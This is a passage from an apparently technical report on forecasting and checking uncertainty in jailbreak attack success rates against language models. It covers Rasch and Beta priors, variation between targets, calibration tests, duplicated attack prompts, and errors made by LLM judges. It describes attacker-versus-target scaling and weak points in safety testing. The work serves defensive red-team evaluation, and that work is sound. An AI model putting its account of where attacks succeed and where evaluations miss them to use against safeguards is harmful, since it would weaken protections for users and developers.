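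The forecasting method was tested on 79 models with 2,622 attack prompts. Each of 200 random splits used 50 models to build the forecast and the other 29 to test it. The number of probes varied from one to 100.

The obvious alternative is the share of probes that succeed. With five probes and a true rate of 50%, that estimate has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Averaging it with the map's prediction reduced the mean error by 5.2 points with five probes, 2.4 points with ten and 0.3 points with 50. The method set the weights automatically. The new target's own success rate got 17% of the weight after one probe and 84% after 50, so the other models' results mattered mainly when there were few probes.

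Harmless probes placed the models on the map about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. A tester might therefore make a first forecast without sending any attacks, but that forecast would rely on a general resemblance between models, which a new safety filter could easily break.

The study also compared the map with item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that separates how able a student is from how hard the questions are. Helm and colleagues used its simplest version, the Rasch model. Applied to attacks, it gives each target a vulnerability v and each prompt a difficulty d, and assumes

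probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v − d)))

The prompt succeeds half the time if v equals d and 73% of the time if v is one unit higher. Results from the known targets show which prompts are difficult, and the new target's results on a few of the prompts give an estimate of v.

This helps because a small random set of probes may be unusually easy. Suppose five probes each succeed on about 60% of known targets, while the full set of prompts averages only 40%. If three of the five succeed on a new target, its raw success rate is 60%, but that is average for these probes, so the Rasch forecast would be near 40%. The model assumes that prompts have the same order of difficulty for every target. A filter that blocks only one kind of prompt would break that assumption.

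The Rasch model was more accurate than the map alone with ten or more probes. Combining the map, the Rasch model and the raw success rate worked best of the methods that used probes. With five probes, the combination's average error was 10.8 points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone.

Helm and colleagues give point forecasts and average errors, but no interval for an individual target. If the errors are normally distributed, an average error of 10.8 points implies a 95% interval of about ±27 points, so a forecast of 50% would have an interval from 23% to 77%. This is probably too narrow for a really new model, because the splits were random and so most test models had close relatives among the 50 used to build the forecast, often from the same developer and year.

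The method also needs every target to have answered the same prompts, which is rare in public data. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) proposes a version of the map that works when systems have answered different questions, and applies it to benchmark scores.

### A starting curve from public results

A forecaster can also put results from other systems into the starting curve of a Beta update. Ergun and colleagues built a predictor that does this. It looks up how often the same AI system succeeded on other public tests, or uses an overall average of about 51% if it has too few results for that system. This starting mean m gets the weight of two attempts. After s successes in n outcomes, the forecast is

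(2m + s) / (2 + n)

If the starting mean m is 70% and one of the first three attempts succeeds, the forecast falls to 48%. After 31 outcomes, m has only 6% of the weight in the forecast.

They entered the predictor in a competition at NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference. Entrants predict whether an AI system answered a question correctly, according to the rules in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, published by AIMS, a Stanford group that studies AI measurement. Nearly all the questions test ability. A few of the public datasets used for the predictor record attacks, but the predictor's results are only indirect evidence about forecasting attacks.

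The competition uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with an outcome counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 79 public combinations of a system and a benchmark, Ergun and colleagues' predictor scored as follows:

| Outcomes seen | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.253 | 0.223 | 0.200 | 0.187 | 0.178 | 0.174 |

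These scores allow a rough split of the uncertainty. The curve is close to what we would expect if the predictor scored about 0.17 when it knew each success rate exactly. The other 0.08 of the starting score then comes from not knowing the rate, and 31 outcomes remove nearly all of it. The 0.17 isn't all chance, because the predictor gives every question in a benchmark the same probability. A method that could tell easy questions from hard ones would score lower.

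Starting from the public results did not improve the forecasts. It scored 0.2003 in the competition's weighted average over the six stages, while starting every forecast at 50% scored 0.1996. One reason is that 46 of the 79 combinations had to use the overall average. A badly wrong starting mean hurt the forecasts early on, since starting every forecast at 10% scored 0.242. By 31 outcomes, the starting mean hardly mattered, with scores of 0.1751 and 0.1742.

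Giving the starting mean too much weight was also costly. A weight of 32 attempts scored 0.229, and a weight of two was the best of the five that Ergun and colleagues tried. The spread between systems explains why. If success rates have mean μ and variance V, the matching Beta curve has a weight of

μ(1 − μ)/V − 1

With a mean of 50% and a variance of 0.084, the starting mean counts as much as almost exactly two attempts. If the rates had had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it should have counted as much as 24 attempts. A forecaster with results from very similar targets should give those results more weight than this predictor does.

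Ergun and colleagues acknowledge that they developed the predictor on the same 79 combinations and never checked whether its intervals contain the true rate often enough. The predictor scored 0.188 in its one online run on hidden data. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), who entered the same competition, report in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* that a trial run covered only eight or nine cases, so the 0.188 score may be partly luck.

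Shan, Yang and Zhao had more success by asking Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate a system's accuracy from its name, a few public facts and some sample questions, then using the estimate as the starting mean. Over 39 hidden cases, the Brier score before the first outcome was 0.199, against 0.25 for a predictor that starts at 50%. On public data, the estimate was about as accurate as one based on four to eight of the system's own outcomes. Nobody has yet shown that this works for attack success, which depends on safeguards that a developer may not have described publicly.

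Submissions closed in November 2026, and AIMS planned to review the leading entries from 1 December. It had not published a final ranking by 5 December.

### What varies from one target to the next

A hierarchical model is the most direct way to forecast attack success rates for a new target. It treats targets as draws from a population, estimates how much success rates vary across that population, and uses the resulting distribution as its prior for the new target. Data from any attempts on that target then narrow the distribution.

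The lines that Panfilov and colleagues fitted are enough for a rough version. Leaving out the four early Llama models, the 23 intercepts have a mean of 1.03 and a standard deviation of 1.13. Treating them as exact and assuming a bell curve gives these 95% intervals for an attacker and a target of equal capability:

| Quantity | Interval for the ASR |
|---|---|
| A typical target, without the four Llama models | 64% to 82% |
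| One new target, without the four Llama models | 23% to 96% |
| One new target, with the four Llama models | 4% to 98% |

The interval for a typical target is narrow because the study covered a fair number of targets, and it would shrink further with more. The interval for one new target would hardly shrink, because it comes from real differences between targets. Reporting the narrow interval as a forecast for next year's model would seriously understate the uncertainty. The choice between 23% and 4% for the bottom of the range depends on how likely the new model is to have safety training as strict as Llama 2's. The forecaster has to judge that from what the developer has revealed.

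A bootstrap can give either kind of interval, depending on what it resamples. Resampling attackers gives an interval for a known target. Resampling whole targets and averaging them gives an interval for the typical target. To forecast one new target, the bootstrap has to draw a single target each time, without averaging. Even then, it can only draw targets like those in the sample, so it would never produce one harder to attack than Llama 2 7B.

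Ensembles work differently. The forecaster fits several models with different assumptions and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Here, one member could use the log-odds gap and another the ratio of scores. They would nearly agree about the targets tested so far and disagree about a future model that scores 99%, which is exactly where the forecaster should be unsure. But members that learned from the same targets can all be wrong in the same way, and their agreement is then misleading. (Helm and colleagues also call one of their methods an ensemble, but it is a weighted average that produces a single number.)

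The choice of statistical method seems to matter less than which quantities the forecaster allows to vary. Panfilov and colleagues compared a Bayesian version of their regression with the bootstrap. The two produced bands of similar width, and on average 4% of measurements fell outside the Bayesian bands and 5% outside the bootstrap bands. Both versions modeled one target at a time, so neither included the differences between targets that dominate the table above. A sensible approach is to fit a hierarchical model, with targets as its units, under each plausible definition of the gap.

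### Why the interval should widen with distance

An error in the slope of a line does little harm near the data and a lot of harm far from it. In log-odds, the variance of a forecast for a new target is roughly

variance between targets + variance of the line at its centre + (distance from the centre)² × variance of the slope

Suppose the tested pairs centre on a gap where the ASR is 50%, and the slope is 1.5 with a standard error of 0.2. If only the slope is uncertain, the forecast one unit below the centre is 18%, with a 95% interval from about 13% to 25%. Four units below the centre, the forecast is 0.25%, with an interval from about 0.05% to 1.2%.

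The second interval's upper bound is 24 times its lower bound, compared with twice for the first, although it looks narrower because it covers only about one percentage point. This matters if an attacker can try many times. With 100 independent attempts on one case, a θ of 0.05% gives a 5% chance of at least one success, while a θ of 1.2% gives about 70%. Intervals for distant targets are therefore easier to judge in log-odds than in percentage points.

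The formula still understates the problem because it assumes that the line stays straight and that distant targets vary as much as nearby ones. There is some direct evidence that borrowed results become less useful with distance. Helm and colleagues put an example of a refusal before each attack prompt, choosing the example that best protected one model. The example reduced the ASR of other models less the further they were from that model on the map.

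Forecasts can also be less accurate for newer systems. Shan and colleagues asked an older model, GPT-4.1, which of two AI systems would score higher. For systems released before its training data ended in June 2024, it was right 21 percentage points more often than a rule that picks the newer system, but for later systems it was right 4 points less often. Newer systems were also harder to rank with an ordinary regression, so missing training data can't fully explain the drop. A forecaster who measured the error on older systems and assumed it would stay the same for new ones would be overconfident.

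### Attacks that nobody has invented yet

All of these methods assume that future attackers will use methods much like the tested ones. Suppose that known attacks succeeded in 200 of 10,000 attempts on a target, so the measured rate is 2% with a standard error of 0.14 points. The forecaster also thinks there is a 20% chance that someone will publish a new method within a year that works 60% of the time. The forecast for an attack at the end of the year is then

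0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 60% = 13.6%

Twelve of those 13.6 points come from a method that nobody has tried. Another 90,000 attempts with known attacks would reduce the standard error to 0.04 points but barely change the forecast. Young gives a similar example, in which a tester runs a million English prompts to learn about another language.

When attackers learn a new method, the success rate of the best available attack on a fixed target can only stay the same or rise, because they can still use the old methods. An interval based on known attacks should therefore extend further upwards than downwards, unless the developer is likely to strengthen the target in the meantime.

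Panfilov and colleagues compared four attacks and found that stronger ones moved the whole curve, so that an attacker could succeed against targets further ahead of it. Stronger attacks also made the curve steeper. A new method would therefore change the slope as well as the intercept. Two attacks that were weaker overall did better than the others against some of the more robust targets, so a developer who tests only with the strongest known attack could miss a weakness in a well-defended model.

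Specially trained attackers could also cause surprises. The capability-gap curve uses an exam score to represent an attacker's skill, so it would underestimate a model that scores poorly on the exam but has been trained to be very good at attacking. Panfilov and colleagues note that attackers trained against one target have often worked poorly on newer ones, which makes the risk less worrying for a new target than for an existing one.

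Forecasters have to estimate the chance that a new method will break a model from other evidence, such as how earlier models fared. Suppose a developer looks at eight past releases that seemed secure at launch and finds that new methods broke three of them within a year. With a flat Beta prior, the estimated chance that a new method will break the next release within a year is 40%, with a 90% interval from about 17% to 66%. The sample size is eight, however many attempts testers made on each release, and the interval assumes that attackers will be about as inventive next year as in the past.

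Testers can add to this evidence by trying to invent new attacks instead of repeating known ones. If several independent teams each spend a month on a target and none finds a new method that works, forecasters have some reason to lower the 40%. The reduction should be small if real attackers will have more time, more people or better models.

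## Checking whether the reported uncertainty can be trusted

A forecaster's success probability, interval and split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can all be wrong. A tester checks them by comparing the forecasts with held-out results, which the forecaster didn't use.

### Scoring forecasts on held-out attempts

Calibration is the simplest check. The tester sets some attempts aside, collects a forecast for each, and groups similar forecasts. If 50 attempts have forecasts near 10%, about five should succeed, though one to nine successes would be unsurprising. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the forecasts and the observed success rates across groups, weighted by group size.

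*DualEval* (2026), which jointly estimates the ability of AI models and the difficulty of test questions, reports a typical calibration check. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.04 to 0.07 on a held-out random fifth of the model–question results. But most models and questions in that fifth also had other results in the fit, so the check is weak evidence of calibration on a model nobody has tested. Small tests also produce an ECE above zero by chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 500 forecasts, spread evenly over ten groups, would have an ECE of about 0.045.

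The Brier score, which averages the squared errors, also rewards forecasts that tell likely successes from unlikely ones. For a case with success probability θ and a forecast q, the expected score is

θ(1 − θ) + (q − θ)²

If an attack's true success rate is θ and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is θ(1 − θ) + (p − θ)². The first term comes from chance and the second from the forecaster's error about θ. With a forecast of 50%, the expected score is 0.25 both when θ is 0.5, where all of it comes from chance, and when θ is 0 or 1, where all of it comes from error about θ. The score therefore tests only total uncertainty, and so does calibration. A forecaster could replace a narrow distribution over θ with a U-shaped one that has the same mean without changing either result.

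Scoring two attempts at each case together distinguishes a forecaster who expects coin flips from one who expects all-or-nothing cases. Suppose the penalty is −log₂ of the probability that the forecaster gave to the pair of outcomes. On all-or-nothing cases, the first forecaster gives each possible pair 25% and gets a penalty of 2 bits, while the second gives "both succeed" and "both fail" 50% each and gets a penalty of 1 bit. On coin-flip cases, the second forecaster's penalty becomes infinite as soon as one attempt succeeds and the other fails.

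### Whether the intervals contain the later rates

On many held-out cases, about 90% of a forecaster's 90% intervals for θ should contain the rates measured later. The share that do is called the coverage. Each rate needs to be measured over many attempts, because a noisy measurement can fall outside a good interval by chance. With 50 attempts at a case where θ is 30%, for example, the measured rate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. If more attempts are impractical, the forecaster can instead give an interval for the number of successes in 50 attempts, which accounts for chance as well as uncertainty about θ.

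Good coverage on new cases doesn't show that the intervals will also cover the rates for new targets. To check that, the tester has to leave out whole targets, forecast each one from the rest, and compare the forecasts with the observed rates. There are rarely enough targets for a firm answer. For example, if 95% intervals contain the true rate only 80% of the time, there is a 38% chance that they will miss no more than one of ten held-out targets.

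Errors on the data used to fit a model are a poor substitute for errors on unseen data. Biroli fitted the barrier model to half of 400 requests and forecast how many of the other half would survive a long attack. On the larger of the two targets, with the stricter of two judges, the typical error was about 16%, compared with 7% when the model was fitted to the same requests it forecast. The alternative Beta curve was off by about 61% on unseen requests. Both halves came from the same list and were tested on the same target, so a new target would be a harder test.

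Some common methods produce intervals that are too narrow even when the data are clean. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and found that bootstrap intervals were overconfident nearly everywhere. On real data, Arawjo compared eight prompts using random sets of 20 items. The usual bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference between two prompts only 88% of the time, and those from a more elaborate version contained it only 82% of the time. If an attack fails 20 times out of 20, every bootstrap resample also contains only failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for a single success rate, runs from 0% to 16%.

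Coverage can also look good for a bad reason, since an interval from 0% to 100% never misses. The interval score guards against this by adding a penalty for misses to the width:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the interval misses

Here α is the allowed miss rate, and lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each percentage point by which the later rate falls outside the interval adds 40 to the score. If the later rate is 45%, an interval from 20% to 40% scores 20 + 40 × 5 = 220, while one from 10% to 50% contains the rate and scores only its width, 40.

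### Checking the whole curve

Interval coverage tests one range of a forecaster's curve over θ. Ahdritz and colleagues proposed a check on the whole curve, which they call higher-order calibration. A forecaster is higher-order calibrated if, among all the cases it gives the same curve, the real values of θ follow that curve. If the curve puts half its weight on 20% and half on 80%, then θ must be 20% in half of those cases and 80% in the other half.

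The tester can't observe θ directly, so they run each case k times and compare the number of successes with what the curve predicts. Suppose 100 cases each get a flat curve and four attempts. A flat curve makes every count from zero to four equally likely. The table compares that forecast with two populations the cases might come from.

| Successes in four attempts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
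| Cases forecast by the flat curve | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cases if every θ is 0.5 | 6 | 25 | 38 | 25 | 6 |
| Cases if half always succeed and half never do | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The average success rate is 50% in every row, so an ordinary calibration check would miss the error, which is obvious from the counts. Checking the counts is equivalent to ordinary calibration with one attempt per case (k = 1) and becomes stricter as k grows. A case's observed rate still differs from its θ by chance. By the paper's bound, the average difference is at most 10 percentage points with 25 attempts per case and 5 points with 100.

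A forecaster who fails the check can repair the curves without building a new model. The paper's method is to group cases with similar forecasts, run a sample from each group k times, and use the observed spread of success rates as that group's new curve. The variance split needs only pairs of attempts. For this, the paper's general bound requires about 74,000 pairs per group to estimate the aleatoric part to within 0.025 with 95% confidence, but that bound is very cautious, and an ordinary sampling-error calculation gives fewer than 400.

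### What the guarantee covers

Ahdritz and colleagues prove that if a forecaster is higher-order calibrated, its estimate of the aleatoric part equals the true aleatoric part, averaged over all the cases with the same forecast, and its estimate of the epistemic part equals the real variance of θ among those cases. The proof makes no assumption about how θ varies. Bayesian methods usually get their guarantees by assuming that the true pattern is among the ones they consider, and that assumption is hard to test.

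If the curve is correct, any range that holds 95% of it is also guaranteed to contain θ for 95% of the cases in the group. The range has to be wider when the curve is slightly wrong. For example, if the curve is off by half a percentage point on average, a 90% range widened by 5 points at each end still contains θ for at least 80% of the cases.

None of this applies to a single case. If a flat curve is correct for a group, the estimated aleatoric variance of 0.167 matches the group's average but is wrong for most of its members, and a forecaster who can't tell the members apart can't improve on that estimate.

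Higher-order calibration also doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who gives every case the same curve, copied from the whole population's success rates, passes perfectly without knowing anything about any particular case. The Brier score would expose this, so a tester needs both checks. The guarantee also holds only while new cases come from the same population. A new target, filter or kind of attacker can break it, and the tester must then collect repeated attempts again.

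### Evidence from images, and the gap for language models

Ahdritz and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures of things such as trucks and deer, each labeled by at least 50 people. People disagree about blurry pictures, and the researchers treated that disagreement as the true aleatoric uncertainty. They trained an ordinary network on other pictures with one label each, then used half of CIFAR-10H to correct its curves and the other half to test them. They sorted pictures into 100 groups by the network's best guess and its confidence.

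| Method | Average error in the aleatoric estimate (entropy) |
|---|---|
| One label per picture | 0.501 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.308 |
| Two labels per picture | 0.307 |
| Five labels per picture | 0.158 |
| Ten labels per picture | 0.088 |
| Fifty labels per picture | 0.026 |

Training eight networks helped about as much as adding one more label. The network's accuracy stayed at about 91% however many labels the correction used, so the only gain was in telling epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. On 36,000 face photographs, the error fell from 0.615 with one label to 0.041 with ten. The best figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers could check them only against the same limited set of labels.

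Repeated outcomes are much easier to get for attacks than for pictures, because a tester can rerun an attack instead of hiring another annotator. However, as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of higher-order calibration on a language model. *JUCAL* (2026) calibrates both kinds of uncertainty together, but for classification. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) splits a language model's uncertainty, counting differences between paraphrases of a question as epistemic and differences between answers to one wording as aleatoric. This method differs from higher-order calibration, and its labels wouldn't suit an attacker who picks a new wording at random each time, because differences between paraphrases are then aleatoric.

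### Near-duplicate prompts

The checks above can all pass even when the reported uncertainty is wrong, if the held-out data have the same fault as the data used to make the forecast. Attack sets often contain many versions of one idea, because people who find a weakness write more prompts around it. The evidence from ten rewordings of one trick is closer to that from one test than from ten separate tests.

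A standard formula shows the cost. If prompts come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of r, then n prompts carry as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 100 prompts in groups of five and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 24. For a success rate of 30%, the standard error is then 9.4 points, though a tester who treats the prompts as independent would report 4.6.

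Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups in public test sets in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. Like Helm and colleagues, they converted each prompt into numbers that reflect its meaning and measured how tightly the prompts cluster. On their scale, 0.5 means the prompts are scattered at random and 1 means they are tightly clustered. Every set scored above 0.6. The standard HarmBench requests scored 0.63, and one set of attacks from Garak, an open tool for probing language models, scored 0.88.

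Their statistical model then estimates the number of clusters, starting with a broad distribution centred on about half the number of prompts. For each possible number, it merges the most similar prompts until that many clusters remain, and assumes that all prompts in a cluster share one θ, with a flat starting curve. It gives more weight to the numbers of clusters that better explain the successes and failures. The overall success rate is an equally weighted average over clusters, so 50 versions of one trick have no more influence than a single unusual prompt.

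The researchers ran four Garak attack sets 25 times each on two small models from 2023 and 2024, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At the high end, this makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.4. The clustered model reduced prediction error on held-out results by 4% to 73%.

For one attack set, the choice of method changed which model looked weaker. The table gives the estimated success rates with 95% intervals.

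| How the prompts count | Mamba | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Each prompt separately | 31% (22% to 40%) | 21% (13% to 28%) |
| Clusters found by the model | 26% (24% to 28%) | 24% (24% to 24%) |
| Clusters labelled by people | 20% (20% to 20%) | 23% (23% to 24%) |

The corrected intervals are narrower than the ordinary ones, which is surprising for a method meant to reduce overconfidence. They seem to describe only the average over the clusters in this test set, without allowing for other clusters that a new set of attacks might contain. The interval from 24% to 28% also excludes the 20% obtained from human labels. The test on held-out results has a similar limit. The researchers deliberately split each cluster between the training and test data, so the test shows only that the model predicts well on new prompts of a kind it has already seen.

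A tester can detect the problem by splitting the data in two ways, once holding out random prompts and once holding out whole clusters. If the intervals cover the held-out success rates in the first split but not in the second, the prompts aren't independent, and the tester should calculate the standard error from the cluster averages instead. With 20 clusters whose success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30/√20, or 6.7 points, and writing more versions of the same tricks barely reduces it. The tester should also decide whether clusters deserve equal weight. If real attackers mostly copy one popular trick, a forecast of their success rate should give that trick's cluster most of the weight, even if this makes the forecast much less certain.

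### Judge errors

Suppose an attack really succeeds 5% of the time. The judge recognises 90% of the successes, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 10% of the failures, which is its false-positive rate. The measured rate is then

0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 14%

Suppose a judge marks 14% of attacks as successful, but two-thirds of those apparent successes are judging mistakes. The 95% interval is about 12% to 16% with 1,000 attempts and 13.8% to 14.2% with 100,000, so collecting more attempts narrows the interval without correcting the error. Testing the forecast on held-out attempts won't reveal the error either if the same judge scores them, because it will again mark about 14% as successes and the forecast will look well calibrated.

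If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This gives (14% − 10%)/(90% − 10%) = 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and traces it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Epidemiologists use the formula to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

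The error rates are estimated from a sample of human-labelled responses, which is usually small. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty and a method for deciding which labels to collect. When successes are rare, the false-positive rate matters most. In this example, an error of 1 point in the false-positive rate moves the corrected rate by 1.2 points, while the same error in the sensitivity moves it by only 0.06 points. If the tester estimates the false-positive rate from 100 labelled failures, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from zero to about 12%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 1,300 labelled failures, even with unlimited attempts.

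Weak judges make this much worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/J², where J is the judge's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. When J is 0.2, the correction multiplies any error in the measured rate by five. The paper also warns against using one set of labels to correct results for several models. Suppose the judge's false-positive rate is 10% on an old target but 13% on a new one, perhaps because the new one writes longer refusals. If the true rate is 5% for both, the old correction gives 8.6% for the new target, and a tester would wrongly report that safety had declined.

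Biroli's human audit shows how inaccurate a real judge can be. In September 2026, Biroli hand-labelled 500 responses from the attack on the smaller target, without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the responses flagged by the main judge were harmful. The figure was 79% for the stricter HarmBench judge and 88% for responses that both judges flagged.

The errors weren't spread evenly. On the 20 hardest requests, two of the 97 labelled responses that only the main judge had flagged were harmful. The judge flagged about 1.4% of all responses to those requests. At that rate, a case that never succeeds has a 76% chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts, so nearly all the apparent progress on the hardest cases came from the judge's errors. Subtracting the judge's average false-positive rate of about 4% would overcorrect, giving these requests a negative success rate.

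The audit also found three harmful responses among 96 that both judges had passed. The judges passed 3.8 million responses, so the same rate would mean that both missed about 120,000 harmful ones, roughly four times as many as they caught between them. Because the sample is small, the real number could be anywhere from 40,000 to 340,000. A tester who reviews only the flagged responses will not find these.

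Arawjo, also writing in September 2026, recommends correcting for the judge every time, even when it agrees closely with people. In simulations, using a judge with a kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect) still led to falsely finding a difference between two systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. On five-point scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. An agreement statistic can be high even when the judge consistently favours one of the systems being compared.

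The correction that Arawjo recommends is prediction-powered inference, which doesn't need separate error rates. The tester has people label a random sample, then adds the average difference between the human and judge labels to the judge's overall rate. Suppose the judge flags 14% of 10,000 attempts. In a random 200 of them it flags 28, and people find only ten real successes. The corrected rate is 14% + (5% − 14%) = 5%. A refined version gives the judge less weight when it is unreliable, and Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are worth:

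effective labels = L / (1 − ρ² × (1 − L/N))

L is the number of human labels, N is the number of attempts, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In this example ρ² is about 0.25, so the judge's verdicts on the other 9,800 attempts add only as much information as about 66 more human labels, making the 200 labels equivalent to about 266. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2.

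People should label a random sample for each system under comparison, and nobody should use those labels to tune the judge. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 labels per system and recommends at least 30, but even 30 is far too few when successes are rare. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, 30 random labels will include no successes about 21% of the time. The judge might then agree with people on all 30, and the method would treat it as perfect. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two invented labels, one false positive and one false negative, and disclosing this in the report. A published result should also name the judge's exact version and prompt, describe how the tester chose the responses to label, and give ρ² and the number of effective labels.

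### Ensembles that share an error

When the members of an ensemble learned from the same older targets, their agreement is a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty. Three of them might forecast 4%, 5% and 6% for a new target whose measured rate turns out to be 40%. Adding members doesn't fix this. If the members' errors have a correlation of r, the average of M members has an error variance of

r + (1 − r)/M

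relative to a single member. With a correlation of 0.8, ten members are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

Disagreement can mislead in the other direction when outcomes really vary. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) tested common measures of epistemic uncertainty on questions with several right answers, such as naming one component needed for fire. They estimated how often each answer should appear by counting how often Wikipedia states it, and defined a model's epistemic error as the distance between its answer probabilities and those frequencies. They then checked whether each measure gave the higher value to the question with the larger error in a pair, which guessing gets right half the time.

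On questions with only one right answer, an ensemble of three language models was right 85% to 87% of the time. On the two sets of questions with several right answers, it was right only 50–51% of the time on one and 58–60% on the other. Measures based on the spread of a single model's answers, or on its internal activity, also did badly, and none exceeded 67%. The researchers used open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Wikipedia counts are a rough substitute for the truth, though counts from two other collections of text gave similar frequencies.

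They also proved that part of the failure is unavoidable, because a single forecast of 50% can mean either that the outcome is random or that it is fixed and the forecaster doesn't know which way. These measures work on ordinary quiz questions because each has only one right answer, so a forecast spread over several answers must reflect missing knowledge.

Their proof about ensembles is a weaker objection than it sounds. If one member forecasts 0% and another 100%, their disagreement is as large as it can be, yet their average of 50% is exactly right when θ is 0.5. Tomov and colleagues count this as a failure because they define epistemic uncertainty as the forecast's actual error, but a forecaster can be unsure about θ and still happen to be right. The experiments are a stronger objection, because a useful measure of ignorance should be larger, on average, where the errors are larger.

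If the members of an ensemble share an error, they all miss in the same direction on held-out targets, and the measured rates fall outside the range of their forecasts. The tester should then set the width of the interval from those misses. Suppose an ensemble forecasts a 5% success rate for a new target, and its members' forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, which gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 9%. If the ensemble's errors on earlier held-out targets had a standard deviation of 1.1 in log-odds, the interval should run from about 0.6% to 31%. Using members built on different data or assumptions may narrow the interval, but only if their errors on held-out targets are less alike. Once the new target is available, repeated attempts on it are better evidence than any amount of agreement between models.

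## Using both kinds of uncertainty in a safety decision

Suppose a forecaster gives an attack a 1% chance of success per attempt on each of two targets. On the known target, testers have run the attack so many times that they can treat θ as exactly 1%. The uncertain target is the earlier case of 98 failures in a row, where a uniform prior leads to a Beta(1, 99) posterior with a mean of 1%. Each target has a single θ that applies to every attempt on it.

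A developer has to decide whether to release each system. It isn't obvious that the developer needs to know anything beyond the 1%.

### The case for reporting only the average

Suppose there will be one attempt, a success causes a fixed loss L, and nobody can learn more before the decision. The kind of uncertainty then makes no difference to the decision. The expected loss is L × E[θ], which is 0.01L for both targets. Even a cautious developer who would pay 0.02L to remove the risk on one target should pay the same to remove it on the other.

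The argument also applies to some decisions about many attempts. If there will be 1,000 attempts and each success causes a loss of L, the expected loss is 10L for both targets, however unsure the forecaster is about θ. A developer who cares only about expected loss can ignore the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

Even if the spread of outcomes matters, the decision depends only on the probability of each number of successes, and labelling part of the spread "epistemic" adds nothing to those probabilities. I think this argument against the split is right in principle, but the 1% alone doesn't determine the probabilities, and whoever publishes a forecast rarely knows how many attempts each reader's system will face. With a curve over θ, readers can calculate the probabilities for their own number of attempts.

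### Where the average is not enough

The two targets look very different over 1,000 attempts.

| Over 1,000 attempts | Known target | Uncertain target |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 10.4 |
| Chance of at least one success | over 99.9% | 91% |
| Chance of more than 20 successes | 0.15% | 13.5% |
| Chance of more than 30 successes | under one in a million | 5% |

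The variance of the number of successes in n attempts is

n × E[θ(1 − θ)] + n² × Var(θ)

The first term comes from chance and the second from ignorance of θ. For the uncertain target, the terms are 9.8 and 98.0 when n is 1,000, so the epistemic share is about 91%. For a single attempt, it is about 1%. The share grows with n because lucky and unlucky attempts partly cancel out, while an error about θ affects every attempt in the same direction. With this particular curve, the epistemic share is n/(n + 100), so it reaches half at 100 attempts.

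Epistemic uncertainty can lower some measures of risk. The uncertain target is less likely to suffer at least one success, because there is a 9% chance that its θ is below one in 1,000, and at that rate every attempt may well fail. The uncertain target is therefore safer if the first success causes the whole loss, as when an attacker needs to steal a password only once.

The order reverses when losses grow faster than the number of successes. If the loss is the square of that number, the expected loss is 110 for the known target and 208 for the uncertain one. Or suppose a response team can handle 20 successes, and only those beyond the 20th do lasting damage. The expected number beyond the 20th is about 0.003 for the known target and 1.5 for the uncertain one, which is several hundred times higher even though the two targets have the same average.

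The developer also needs the curve when there is a limit on the acceptable success rate. If a contract requires θ to be below 3%, the known target certainly meets the limit, while the uncertain target has a 5% chance of exceeding it. If the limit is 0.5%, the known target certainly exceeds it, while the uncertain target has a 39% chance of meeting it. The developer therefore has to state both the limit and how sure it wants to be of meeting it.

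### What another test is worth

Being able to test before deciding matters even if every successful attack causes the same loss. Suppose each success causes a loss of one unit, there will be 1,000 attempts after release, and a new filter would stop the attack completely. Using the filter would cause a loss of 12 units, mostly because it also blocks legitimate customers. Without more evidence, the developer should release both systems without the filter, since the expected loss from attacks is only 10 units.

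More attempts on the known target can't change that decision. On the uncertain target, the developer could first run 100 more attempts in a private test, where successes do no harm.

| Result of 100 more attempts | Probability | Expected loss without the filter | Best choice | Expected loss after that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No successes | 49.7% | 5 | Release as it is | 5 |
| One success | 25.1% | 10 | Release as it is | 10 |
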